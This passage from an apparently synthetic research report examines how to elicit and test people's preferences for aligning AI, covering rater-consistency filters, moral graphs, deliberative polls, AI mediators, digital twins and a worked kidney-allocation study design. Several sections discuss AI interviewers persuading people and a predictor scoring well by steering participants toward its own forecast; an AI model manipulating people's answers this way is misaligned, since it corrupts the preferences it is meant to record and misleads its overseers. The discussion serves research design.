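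The paper contains the 18.6% figure, but its appendix makes the result less impressive. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority view. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. If the percentage refers to the 17 changes, there were about 91 requests, and if it combines both tests, there were about 150. The filter removed half of the raters, and the researchers didn't report what removing a random half would have done.

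The bigger problem is what they counted as inconsistency. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected from a random set of the same person's ratings.

This measures how much someone's ratings vary across *different* requests on the same theme. Suppose one rater gives every request about animal cruelty a 90, while another gives the mild ones 20 and the graphic ones 90. If their other ratings vary equally, the second rater counts as less consistent, though that rater may just be paying closer attention.

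The less consistent half also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign that unstable ratings bias the data toward permissiveness. It could equally mean that people with more lenient views make finer distinctions. In that case, removing the less consistent raters would make the results stricter by excluding people who disagree. Demographic traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter might remove an opinion from the data without visibly excluding any demographic group.

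*PluriHarms* treats disagreement about harm as information about people, and found that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than a consensus. Its approach can't make random ratings useful, but it is a reason to make sure ratings are random before discarding them. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say nobody knows yet whether filtering produces better reward models.

On this evidence, it seems safer to discard individual answers than to exclude the people who gave them. Someone who rates "Hello" as both 10 and 100 has revealed nothing useful about greetings, but may have firm views about honesty. And a person who wavers over a hard moral question may be the one considering the most sides of it, as in the kidney studies.

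Even a proper test, which repeats identical questions, would misclassify some people. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, someone who gives matching answers 80% of the time in the long run will score 70% or lower about one time in five, so a cutoff at 70% would remove many such people by chance.

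## Interviews, deliberation and models that predict people's answers

A rating records which reply a person preferred, but not what they cared about when they chose it. An interviewer can ask them, and language models have made long interviews inexpensive to run. An AI interviewer could also point out a conflict between the person's preferences, explain it and listen to their response, but it could talk them into a particular way of resolving it.

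### From a chat to a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should handle a difficult question. The sample matched the country's mix of age, sex and politics. Participants picked one of three questions: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Then:

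1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what the person pays attention to when making a choice of this kind. If they answer with a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", it asks what good thing the rule protects. If they get stuck, it asks for a story from their own life, or about somebody they admire.
2. The chatbot drops anything that matters only as a means. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you want it to be open and you want it to suit a close conversation, but only the second wish reflects what you value about the friendship.
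3. It writes up the rest as a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to look out for. The person can edit the card until it fits.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one card's value to another's. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.

If most readers say yes, the moral graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. Value A counts as wiser than value B here if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it with something else. PageRank, a formula originally used to rank web pages, then identifies the top-ranked values, giving more weight to arrows from values that also rank highly.

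The pizza eater might replace good taste and fresh breath with a value like enjoying lunch without spoiling the afternoon. That value would explain why both considerations matter, but it wouldn't determine which topping to choose.

The process took a median of 15 minutes and gave 97% of people a card. After duplicates were merged, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented. When people saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% said their card's position was fair. But the experiments with swapped ratings found that people also endorse answers they never gave. And someone can think their card's position is fair without wanting an AI to follow the "wiser" card on their behalf.

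Two other results are weaker than they look. Participants were as likely to pick cards from a different question as cards from their own question (38.3% against 38.2%), which Klingefjord and colleagues take as evidence that the values apply to new situations. But people may have picked whatever sounded nice, especially as the researchers had already selected cards similar to each person's own. The researchers also report that the graph brings out expertise. Their evidence is that "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among the 60 people who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank rankings as more participants' judgments were added. But this is one value on one question, and only about 13 of the 60 had expressed it.

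### The story does some of the work

The fourth step comes closest to explaining an inconsistency, but it isn't neutral. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, then asked people whether it was one. They acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. One way to check would be to have GPT-4 write a second story in which somebody moves the other way, and show it to different people. If most of them also called that move wise, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

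The method also has no way to resolve cycles. The trial produced one small cycle, a loop of values each judged wiser than the one before, and the researchers ignored the arrows in it. They suggest that cycles could require separate personalized models or a vote. The graph gave no recommendation for about 4% of conflicts.

The trial covered only the United States, didn't retest people to see whether they would produce the same card, and didn't train a model on the result. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) has since made the moral graph one part of a wider program for aligning AI and institutions together.

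Klingefjord and colleagues think CEV treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI must simulate. They would rather record what people care about now, in a form that anyone can inspect. But they also imagine a superintelligent AI adding new values and arrows for people to check. Having people approve each short step before the AI takes the next would be a cautious version of extrapolation, though their approval would again depend on who tells the story.

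### Systems that make people reflect first

Other systems try to get people to think before recording their answers. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes one that asks a person for feedback on examples of an AI's behavior. A language model guesses which features the person was judging by and suggests others they could have used, and the person explains why each one does or doesn't matter. This continues until the person confirms that the system's account of their value has settled. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new behavior. The person's confirmation doesn't show that they would give the same answers a week later.

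*PreCare* (2025) applies the idea to advance care planning, where people decide what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Its chatbot grades each reply and asks for more if the reply isn't detailed enough. Asking for more is sensible when somebody writes "whatever is best", but grading replies this way rewards fluent reasons, which people can give even for choices they didn't make.

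A third system, described in *AI and My Values* (2026), shows people an account of their own values. Participants chatted with a bot called Day, and an AI used the chats to map what they cared about and write replies in their voice. Participants then went through the results with an interviewer and disputed whatever looked wrong. They rated the replies without knowing which were meant to sound like them. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports that replies based on their chats reached 77% alignment on personalized questions, compared with 25% for replies from a persona designed to be their opposite. This is a weak test, because an opposite persona is easy to beat. A more awkward problem is that seeing the AI's account changed how participants saw themselves, so the AI partly caused their agreement with it at the end.

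*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) proposes a better check. Participants play a role-playing game about privacy, and a language model helps turn what they did and said into a moral profile. The researchers then test whether the profile predicts the participants' choices in new scenarios, which even a flattering, well-written profile may fail to do.

### A weekend in Dallas

Interviews usually involve one person and one machine. Deliberative polls give people more to react to. They are designed to find out what the public would think if people had time, good information and opponents to talk to. This seems close to a modest version of CEV.

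*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the best-measured deliberations, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend in discussion at a Dallas hotel. They read balanced briefings, talked in groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. Another 844 people stayed at home and answered the same questions.

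On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans had started far apart, with many people at both extremes. By Sunday the parties had moved closer together on 20 of them, while the people at home had hardly changed their views. The largest shifts reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later. The deliberators had moved much of the way back to their old views, and the effect on their policy attitudes, compared with the people at home, seemed to have disappeared. But just before the 2020 election, Biden led Trump by 28 points among the deliberators and by only 4 points in the comparison group. The researchers attribute this lasting difference to the deliberators' greater political engagement.

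They don't think the return to old views matters for a public consultation, since its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. An AI built on CEV can't dismiss it so easily. If the deliberators had forgotten what they learned, their answers on that Sunday were better informed, and the AI should prefer them. If a friendly group had swayed them and they changed their minds at home, it should prefer the later answers. Reminding people of the arguments after ten months, and then asking again, would help to distinguish these explanations.

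Discussion also seems to change people's opinions more than reading does. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues note that people in earlier deliberative polls who were given only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. So an AI that explains an inconsistency on a screen might get a different answer from one that arranges a discussion of it, even if the facts are identical.

We also can't tell from averages what any one person would conclude. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that people who deliberate tend to change places relative to one another instead of all shifting in the same direction.

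### An AI in the chair

In *AI can help humans find common ground*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Participants write down their opinions, the AI drafts a group statement, the participants criticize it, and the AI revises it. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, people preferred the AI's statements to human-written ones 56% of the time. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after unmediated discussion.

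At an event described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, Tessler said that opinions shifted by small but significant amounts and that views on entrenched issues largely stayed the same. The drop in division was measured in groups at the end of the process, so it isn't evidence that people kept their new views for longer than the voters in Dallas did. An audience member questioned whether the system gets people to reason their way to agreement or merely finds agreement that was already there. Finding existing agreement would be useful for CEV, but it wouldn't show what anyone would want after further thought.

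### The interviewer as persuader

An AI that interviews people, explains the conflicts in their preferences and writes up the result could influence them at each step, even if nobody told it to. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured how much ordinary chatbots influence people. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of participants discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers encouraged participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner and didn't set it up to persuade anyone.

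The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes, and 44% of the people who had one said it had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for general political questions and 1.30 for questions about AI chatbots. Some of that movement is ordinary wavering, but the chatbots shifted views compared with the travel group. Chatbots instructed to persuade had larger effects in earlier research, so an AI steering people toward a particular answer could probably shift their views more. The results also come from 2025 models and may not hold for later ones.

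Reassuringly, the chatbots on average moved people in similar directions to the deliberative polls, while talking about travel didn't. Hewitt and colleagues read this as a sign that the chatbots' influence was broadly healthy. That seems fair for the direction of the changes, but unlike the deliberative polls, the chatbots hadn't brought Democrats and Republicans closer together.

All six chatbots had very similar effects. Having several AI systems explain the same conflict, and checking whether a person's answer changes, would be a weak test if the systems all push people towards the same answer. Giving people the case for each side, as in the experiments with Allais's problem, would be a stronger test.

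### Simulating a thousand people

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines a person's will as their final deliberate judgments across all possible futures. Nobody can be interviewed about every possible future, so an AI built on CEV would have to predict most of the answers.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to predict individuals' answers. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also took surveys and played games for money. The researchers gave a language model what each person had said and asked it to answer other questions as that person would. Two weeks later, the participants answered the questions again. On the General Social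 Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, their answers matched their earlier ones 79.5% of the time.

The table gives that survey's results from the current version of the study. Claude Opus 5.5 made the predictions in the middle three rows. The last column gives each score divided by 79.5%.

| What the prediction used | Correct | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
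| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% | 95% |

The study's first version became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a ratio like those in the last column, not a rate of agreement. Such ratios make a model look better than it is, because giving everybody the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about the individual. Measured from that baseline, the model got halfway to people's own consistency with the interview, and two thirds of the way with the interview and survey together. That is still impressive for a model that had never seen the person answer those questions.

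The ratio can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Two of their answers will match 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 80% of the time. Its ratio would be 80/68, or about 118%. Matching people's own consistency is a useful benchmark, but a model that reaches it may not be predicting their answers as well as possible.

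The interviews didn't help predict people's choices in games with real money at stake. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice worked about as well. Park and colleagues attribute this to "hyper-rationality": the simulations come closer than real people do to the choices that would earn the most. This bias is especially unfortunate for this report's question, because a simulated pizza eater might lose their circular preferences only because the model makes people more consistent than they are. The result would look just like a person who had reflected and become consistent.

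The simulations also exaggerated the effects of experiments. Across five published studies that the researchers repeated, even the best-informed prompted simulations showed effects typically 4.9 times as large as the real ones. An AI that tried ten explanations on a simulated person could therefore see the answers vary widely when the real person's answers would barely change.

### Harder tests for digital twins

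A model built to answer as one specific person is often called a digital twin. The dataset Twin-2K-500 contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each, and twins built from it had predicted people's answers with about 72% accuracy, or 88% relative to people's own consistency. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to hiring algorithms, and compared their answers with their twins'.

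| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (a language model's default answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Moderate answers score fairly well, so random answers already earn 0.629, and the 500 answers add almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with demographic facts alone. Correlation is more revealing because it shows whether people who score high have twins who score high. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

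*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same when models estimated people's personality scores from their writing. A low average error often meant only that the model's estimates were close to typical scores.

Park and colleagues respond to this criticism. Their demographic simulations had the same fault, agreeing more often with a generic simulation than with the person they were meant to represent. But their interview and survey simulations matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64%. Their newer model may explain some of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results, and so may the questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a standard attitude survey, partly from answers to other attitude questions, while Peng and colleagues used a wide range of new tasks. An AI built on CEV would ask about situations that nobody has been in, so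 Peng and colleagues' less favorable results are more relevant.

Good scores on known questions also don't show when an AI could stop asking people what they want. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks don't establish how much we could reduce measurement of real people.

### Predicting a change of mind

Perfectly predicting people's present answers would not settle CEV's main question, because CEV depends on how people change their minds. A model that predicted your current views exactly but also predicted that they would never change would pass every test above and miss every change of mind.

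The closest test so far comes from Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. In 2017, a South Korean deliberative poll considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues used the records of 498 people from its first survey to create simulated participants, giving each one the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated participants read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. The researchers ran this with six language models. Here are the shares in favor of resuming construction, among those who picked a side:

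| | Real panel | Six simulated panels |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| After the information | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| After the discussion | 59% | 31% to 49% |

Every simulated panel ended up opposing the reactors, while the real one supported them. The simulations missed the real panel's final figure by 10 to 29 points, whereas a forecast of no change would have missed it by about 2. Simulated participants who saw only their own contributions ended up with similar opinions, so the debate didn't cause most of the change in the simulations.

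When the researchers presented an argument for the other side as something the simulated participant had said earlier, 81% to 93% of the participants switched sides. People do something similar when an experimenter swaps their answers, though the language models may just have been following the prompt.

This test was hard to pass because it used only five facts about each person, much less than a two-hour interview provides, and a short debate instead of the real panel's three-day session. It also compared only group totals, because the organizers hadn't released individual answers from the later surveys. Group totals can hide changes when people move in opposite directions.

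A proper test would follow individuals. The AI interviews a person and predicts what they will say after hearing about a conflict in their preferences. The researchers seal the prediction, hold the conversation, and compare the prediction with the person's answer. Suppose 25 out of 100 people change their answer to a yes-or-no question. Predicting no change for everyone is right 75% of the time. If the AI predicts that 20 people will change and 15 of them do, its accuracy is 85%, because it also correctly predicts that 70 people won't change. The extra 10 percentage points are the evidence that it can predict considered answers.

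The test needs a second group that only answers the question again, because some people would change their answers anyway. If the model predicts this group's answers equally well, it may have learned only which people tend to change their answers, not how they think.

The AI that makes the prediction also shouldn't conduct the conversation, or at least shouldn't know its prediction while doing so. Otherwise it could score well by steering people toward the answer it expected, and in a ten-minute chat that wouldn't take much steering.

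Researchers can run this test only on conversations that people can have. They could start with an hour's discussion, then try a weekend, then a year of occasional talks, and see how quickly the predictions get worse. If a forecast covered the fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky imagined, the AI would have been acting on it for decades before anyone could check it.

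## A worked design for eliciting and testing a preference

The procedure in this section is an illustration assembled from published experiments, and nobody has run it as a whole. Benjamin and colleagues came closest with their retirement study, but they gave people no arguments for either side and didn't compare different explanations.

Suppose Nora is helping to decide how an AI should allocate donated kidneys. She agrees with the rule that having children should make no difference to who gets one. She then judges two cases, in which the patients are alike in every other way:

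| | Patient A | Patient B | Nora's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Waited 7 years, no children | Waited 5 years, no children | A |
| Second case | Waited 7 years, no children | Waited 5 years, three young children | B |

Only B's children differ between the cases, so under her rule the same patient should get the kidney both times.

### Before the conflict comes up

The first step is to record Nora's answers, including how strongly she agrees with the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck made people wait 30 seconds before accepting a rule, and told them not to accept it if they could think of situations where it would give them the wrong option. Nora should get the same warning, or she may agree with the rule just because it sounds good. Half of the participants see the rule first and half see the cases first, in case the order affects whether they later give up the rule or their answers to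 the cases.

The two cases appear among dozens of others. Each appears twice, with the patients swapped and their details rearranged, as in the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues. The repeats show how much her answers vary by chance.

The second step is to check that Nora understands. Benjamin and colleagues' participants had to answer nearly all of the quiz questions correctly before continuing. They also had to assume certain facts, such as free medical insurance and no inflation. Nora needs facts like these too, because if she imagines B's children going into care while someone else imagines a healthy second parent, they are answering different questions. She then applies the rule to a new pair of patients, and if she gets this wrong, the AI explains the rule again.

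Better understanding may not remove the conflict. Half of Benjamin and colleagues' participants had some training in probability before making their choices. They averaged 5.6 inconsistencies, compared with 6.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Two explanations of the same conflict

The third step is to show Nora the conflict. Here is one way to explain it:

> You agreed that having children should make no difference to who gets a kidney. But when patient B had children, you gave B the kidney. Going by your rule and your first choice, it should have gone to A both times.

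Here is another:

> You gave the kidney to A when neither patient had children, and to B when three young children depended on B. Under a rule you accepted earlier, those children would not affect the choice.

Both explanations are accurate, but the first favors changing the choice in the second case. "But" makes that choice sound like a lapse, and "your rule" suggests that the rule reflects Nora's own view better than the choice does. The explanation also treats her first choice as fixed, although giving the kidney to B both times would satisfy the rule too. The second explanation favors dropping the rule. It mentions the children twice, points out that they are young, and says that the rule "ignores" them.

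A more even version might be:

> You agreed with a rule that having children should make no difference to who gets a kidney. You chose A in the first case and B in the second. The cases differ only in whether B has children, and the rule would give the kidney to the same patient in both. You can change any of these answers or leave them all as they are.

This version still puts the rule first, and bringing up the conflict at all suggests to Nora that she should fix it. One remedy is to also show her pairs of answers that don't conflict. In the first round of Benjamin and colleagues' review, people saw an average of 9.9 pairs that conflicted and 10.1 that didn't, so seeing two answers side by side didn't mean that something was wrong.

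Since nobody can be sure a wording is neutral, the test randomly assigns each person one of the two slanted explanations. If people respond the same way to both, the even version is probably safe to use. All versions must report Nora's answers correctly, because people often defend answers that an experimenter has secretly swapped.

### Arguments and responses

In the fourth step, Nora reads a short argument for each side, in random order. The argument for the rule is that a childless patient's life is worth as much as a parent's, and that some people have no children because they couldn't have any. The argument for her choice is that B's death would harm three children as well as B, and that this harm matters more than two extra years of waiting. To check that the arguments are equally strong, researchers could ask people who already hold each view to write the best case for it.

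The fifth step offers four responses:

- Change one or both choices.
- Give up the rule, or rewrite it.
- Change a choice and the rule.
- Leave it as it is.

Each response should take the same effort. In the experiment by Herweg and colleagues, people had to click a "Make Changes" button before they could revise anything, which made changing nothing the easiest option. If Nora leaves the conflict standing, the AI asks whether she accepts it, is undecided, doesn't follow the explanation, or wants to stop.

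She may prefer to rewrite the rule so that children count only when the patients have waited about equally long. The AI needs a rule that also works for future patients, so it should then test the new one on a case she hasn't seen, such as a childless patient who has waited 12 years and a parent who has waited five.

The sixth step is to ask her what should decide when a rule she accepts clashes with her judgment about a case: the rule, the judgment, whichever she is surer of, or no single answer for all cases. This question should come after a break and use a different subject, such as school places. If it came straight after she had changed her choice to fit the rule, she might say that rules should win just to match what she had done.

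The seventh step is a second session two to four weeks later, the gap Benjamin and colleagues used. Nora judges the same cases again, twice each, before anybody mentions the conflict. She then hears either the same explanation as before or the other one, with half of the participants hearing each. A comparison group goes through both sessions without explanations or arguments.

### How much of the change is noise?

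Suppose Nora leans toward B in the second case and picks it 90% of the time. By the same calculation as for the kidney studies, her answers on two independent occasions will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). So if 18% of people like Nora change their answers between sessions, it is possible that none of them has changed their mind.

Repeating questions within a session helps separate noise from real change. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preference stays the same within a block of questions, so any reversal must come from error. If each answer has probability e of being an error, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 32% means that e is 20%.

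The same assumption gives an estimate of how many people changed their minds between sessions. Let w be the share of repeated answers that differ within a session, b the share that differ between sessions, and c the share of people whose preference really changed. People who haven't changed give different answers at the rate w. People who have changed give the *same* answer only if exactly one of their two answers is an error, which also happens at the rate w, so they give different answers at the rate 1 − w. This means that

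b = (1 − c)w + c(1 − w), so c = (b − w) ÷ (1 − 2w).

If 18% of answers differ within a session and 34% differ between sessions, c is 0.16 ÷ 0.64, or 25%. The formula assumes that both sessions are equally noisy and that people who answer erratically are no more likely than others to change their minds. The kidney studies also repeated cases within sessions, but their main stability figures combine these with repeats between sessions, so they don't separate noise from change.

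Repeats can also show whether someone really wants to break a rule. Birnbaum and Bahra imagine two people, Jane and Joe, who answer two questions about the same rule in each of 20 blocks:

| | Blocks with two violations | Blocks with one | Blocks with none | Total violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 2 | 9 | 9 | 13 of 40 |
| Joe | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 of 40 |

Jane's nine mixed blocks imply an error rate of 34%. Someone who always wanted to follow the rule but made errors at that rate would break it twice in the same block in about two blocks out of 20, as Jane did. Joe's error rate is only 11%, so errors alone should produce about a quarter of such a block on average, but he has four. Joe seems to have preferred to break the rule sometimes, although he broke it less often than Jane.

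Collecting this much evidence takes a long time. Birnbaum and Bahra's participants spent up to three hours answering questions about gambles. An AI might reasonably ask Nora for that much time before it allocates kidneys, but not before a minor decision like ordering her a pizza.

The comparison is misleading when people remember their earlier answers. Suppose that nobody's preference changes and that 18% of answers would differ between any two independent askings. If some people repeat a remembered answer within a session, the within-session figure might fall to 10%. A few weeks later they have forgotten it, so the between-session figure is still 18%. The formula then gives 0.08 ÷ 0.80, or 10%, as the share of people who changed their minds, although nobody did.

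In their second study, Birnbaum and Bahra put at least 107 other questions between repeats of the same question. Researchers could also vary this number. If answers differ more often when more questions separate the repeats, people probably looked consistent because they remembered their earlier answers.

Using more than two sessions helps less than one might expect. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, report that people reverse fewer choices between sessions that are closer together, and they attribute this to drifting preferences. But fading memory of earlier answers could produce the same pattern. Preferences can also change within a session, especially if people are working out what they think as they answer, and this method would count those changes as errors.

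### What two groups can show about one person

Now suppose that 200 people like Nora hear the first explanation, and 60% of them repair their choice to fit the rule. Another 200 hear the second explanation, and 45% do. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) = 0.15 ± 0.097,

or about 5 to 25 points. So the wording almost certainly made some difference on average.

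As in the example of the man selling his car, opposite changes can cancel out, so the gap doesn't show how many *individuals* would have answered differently after the other explanation. Take the 60% and 45% as exact, and let t be the share of people who would repair their choice after either one. The other shares follow by subtraction:

| | Would repair after the second | Would not repair after the second | Total |
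|---|---|---|---|
| Would repair after the first | t | 0.60 − t | 0.60 |
| Would not repair after the first | 0.45 − t | t − 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

No share can be negative, so t must be between 0.05 and 0.45. The people whose answer depends on the explanation are the ones who would repair after only one of the two:

(0.60 − t) + (0.45 − t) = 1.05 − 2t.

This is 15% if t is 0.45 and 95% if t is 0.05. When t is 0.05, 55% would repair only after the first explanation and 40% only after the second.

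*Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) gives the general version of these limits. For two groups with shares p and q, t lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). Medical researchers use the same limits to work out how many patients a treatment might harm even though it helps on average. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that random assignment can't narrow the limits, because nobody is in both groups, and that the true figure reaches either limit only under extreme conditions.

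The 95% is hard to believe. If people's responses to the two explanations were independent, t would be 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27, and 51% of people would be sensitive to the wording. People who repair their choice after one explanation are probably more likely than others to repair it after the other, which would put the figure between 15% and 51%. This assumption is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it.

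Knowing more about people beforehand can narrow the range without that assumption. Suppose half of each group agreed strongly with the rule at the start. Among them, 90% repair their choice after the first explanation and 80% after the second. Among the rest, the figures are 30% and 10%. The overall shares are still 60% and 45%, but between 10% and 30% of the first half could be sensitive to the wording, and between 20% and 40% of the second half. Averaging the two ranges gives 15% to 35%. *What's the Harm?* (2022) proves that calculating the limits separately for each kind of person and then averaging them gives the tightest range the data allow. This is why the first step records how strongly Nora agrees with the rule.

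Giving Nora both explanations doesn't fully solve the problem, because she can't forget the first one. If she sticks to her earlier answer, that will hide some of the effect of the wording. Noise can make that effect look larger than it is, because she might have changed her answer even if she had heard the same explanation twice.

In the second session, half of the participants hear the same explanation again, to control for noise. If 18% of them change their response, compared with 30% of those who hear the other explanation, the new wording probably accounts for the extra 12 percentage points. But this measures the effect on people who already know about the conflict. We can still only predict how Nora would have responded if she had heard the other explanation first.

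### From results to action

The tests can estimate how likely an answer is to be unreliable, but they can't determine how much unreliability is acceptable. One simple rule is to act on an answer only if

chance that it is wrong × harm of acting on a wrong answer < cost of waiting.

If acting on a wrong answer would be 20 times as bad as waiting, the AI should act only when the chance of error is below 5%. That ratio is a value judgment. Bernheim and colleagues make another by treating wrongly discarding a sound choice as worse than failing to catch a bad one, on the grounds that overruling people requires strong evidence. That seems right for choices that affect only the person making them, but less clearly so for Nora's, because her choices affect whether other people live or die.

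Waiting isn't always possible either. An AI can leave a choice of pizza toppings unresolved, but if it doesn't allocate a kidney, nobody gets it. Arbital suggests that someone who can bring only one kind of juice to two people with different tastes look for one both can accept, and otherwise perhaps flip a coin. A lottery between A and B might be a fair last resort, though choosing to use one is itself a value judgment.

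The table lists the main patterns the tests could produce and a reasonable response to each. Even a perfectly reliable answer from Nora is only one person's view about who should get a kidney, so the AI would still have to combine it with other people's.

| Result | How it might look for Nora | What an AI could reasonably do | Value judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and robust to wording | She chooses B in the second case nine times out of ten, in both sessions and after either explanation | Treat this as her considered preference, and ask again if she learns something relevant | Whether nine out of ten is enough, and how long an answer has to last |
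| Stable but dependent on wording | Her answers barely vary, but people like her usually choose A after the first explanation and B after the second | Ask directly about what each wording emphasizes, and meanwhile rank neither patient above the other, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule would | How large an effect of wording is tolerable |
| Unstable | Her answers differ within a session almost as often as coin tosses would | Give her latest answer no special weight, ask again another day, and use a default she has approved if the decision can't wait | When to stop asking, and which defaults to offer her |
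| Unresolved | She understands the conflict and keeps the rule and both choices | Record all three answers, and if the AI has to act, follow what she said should settle such conflicts or ask her about the case at hand | Whether the AI may act while the conflict stands, and who decides if she won't |
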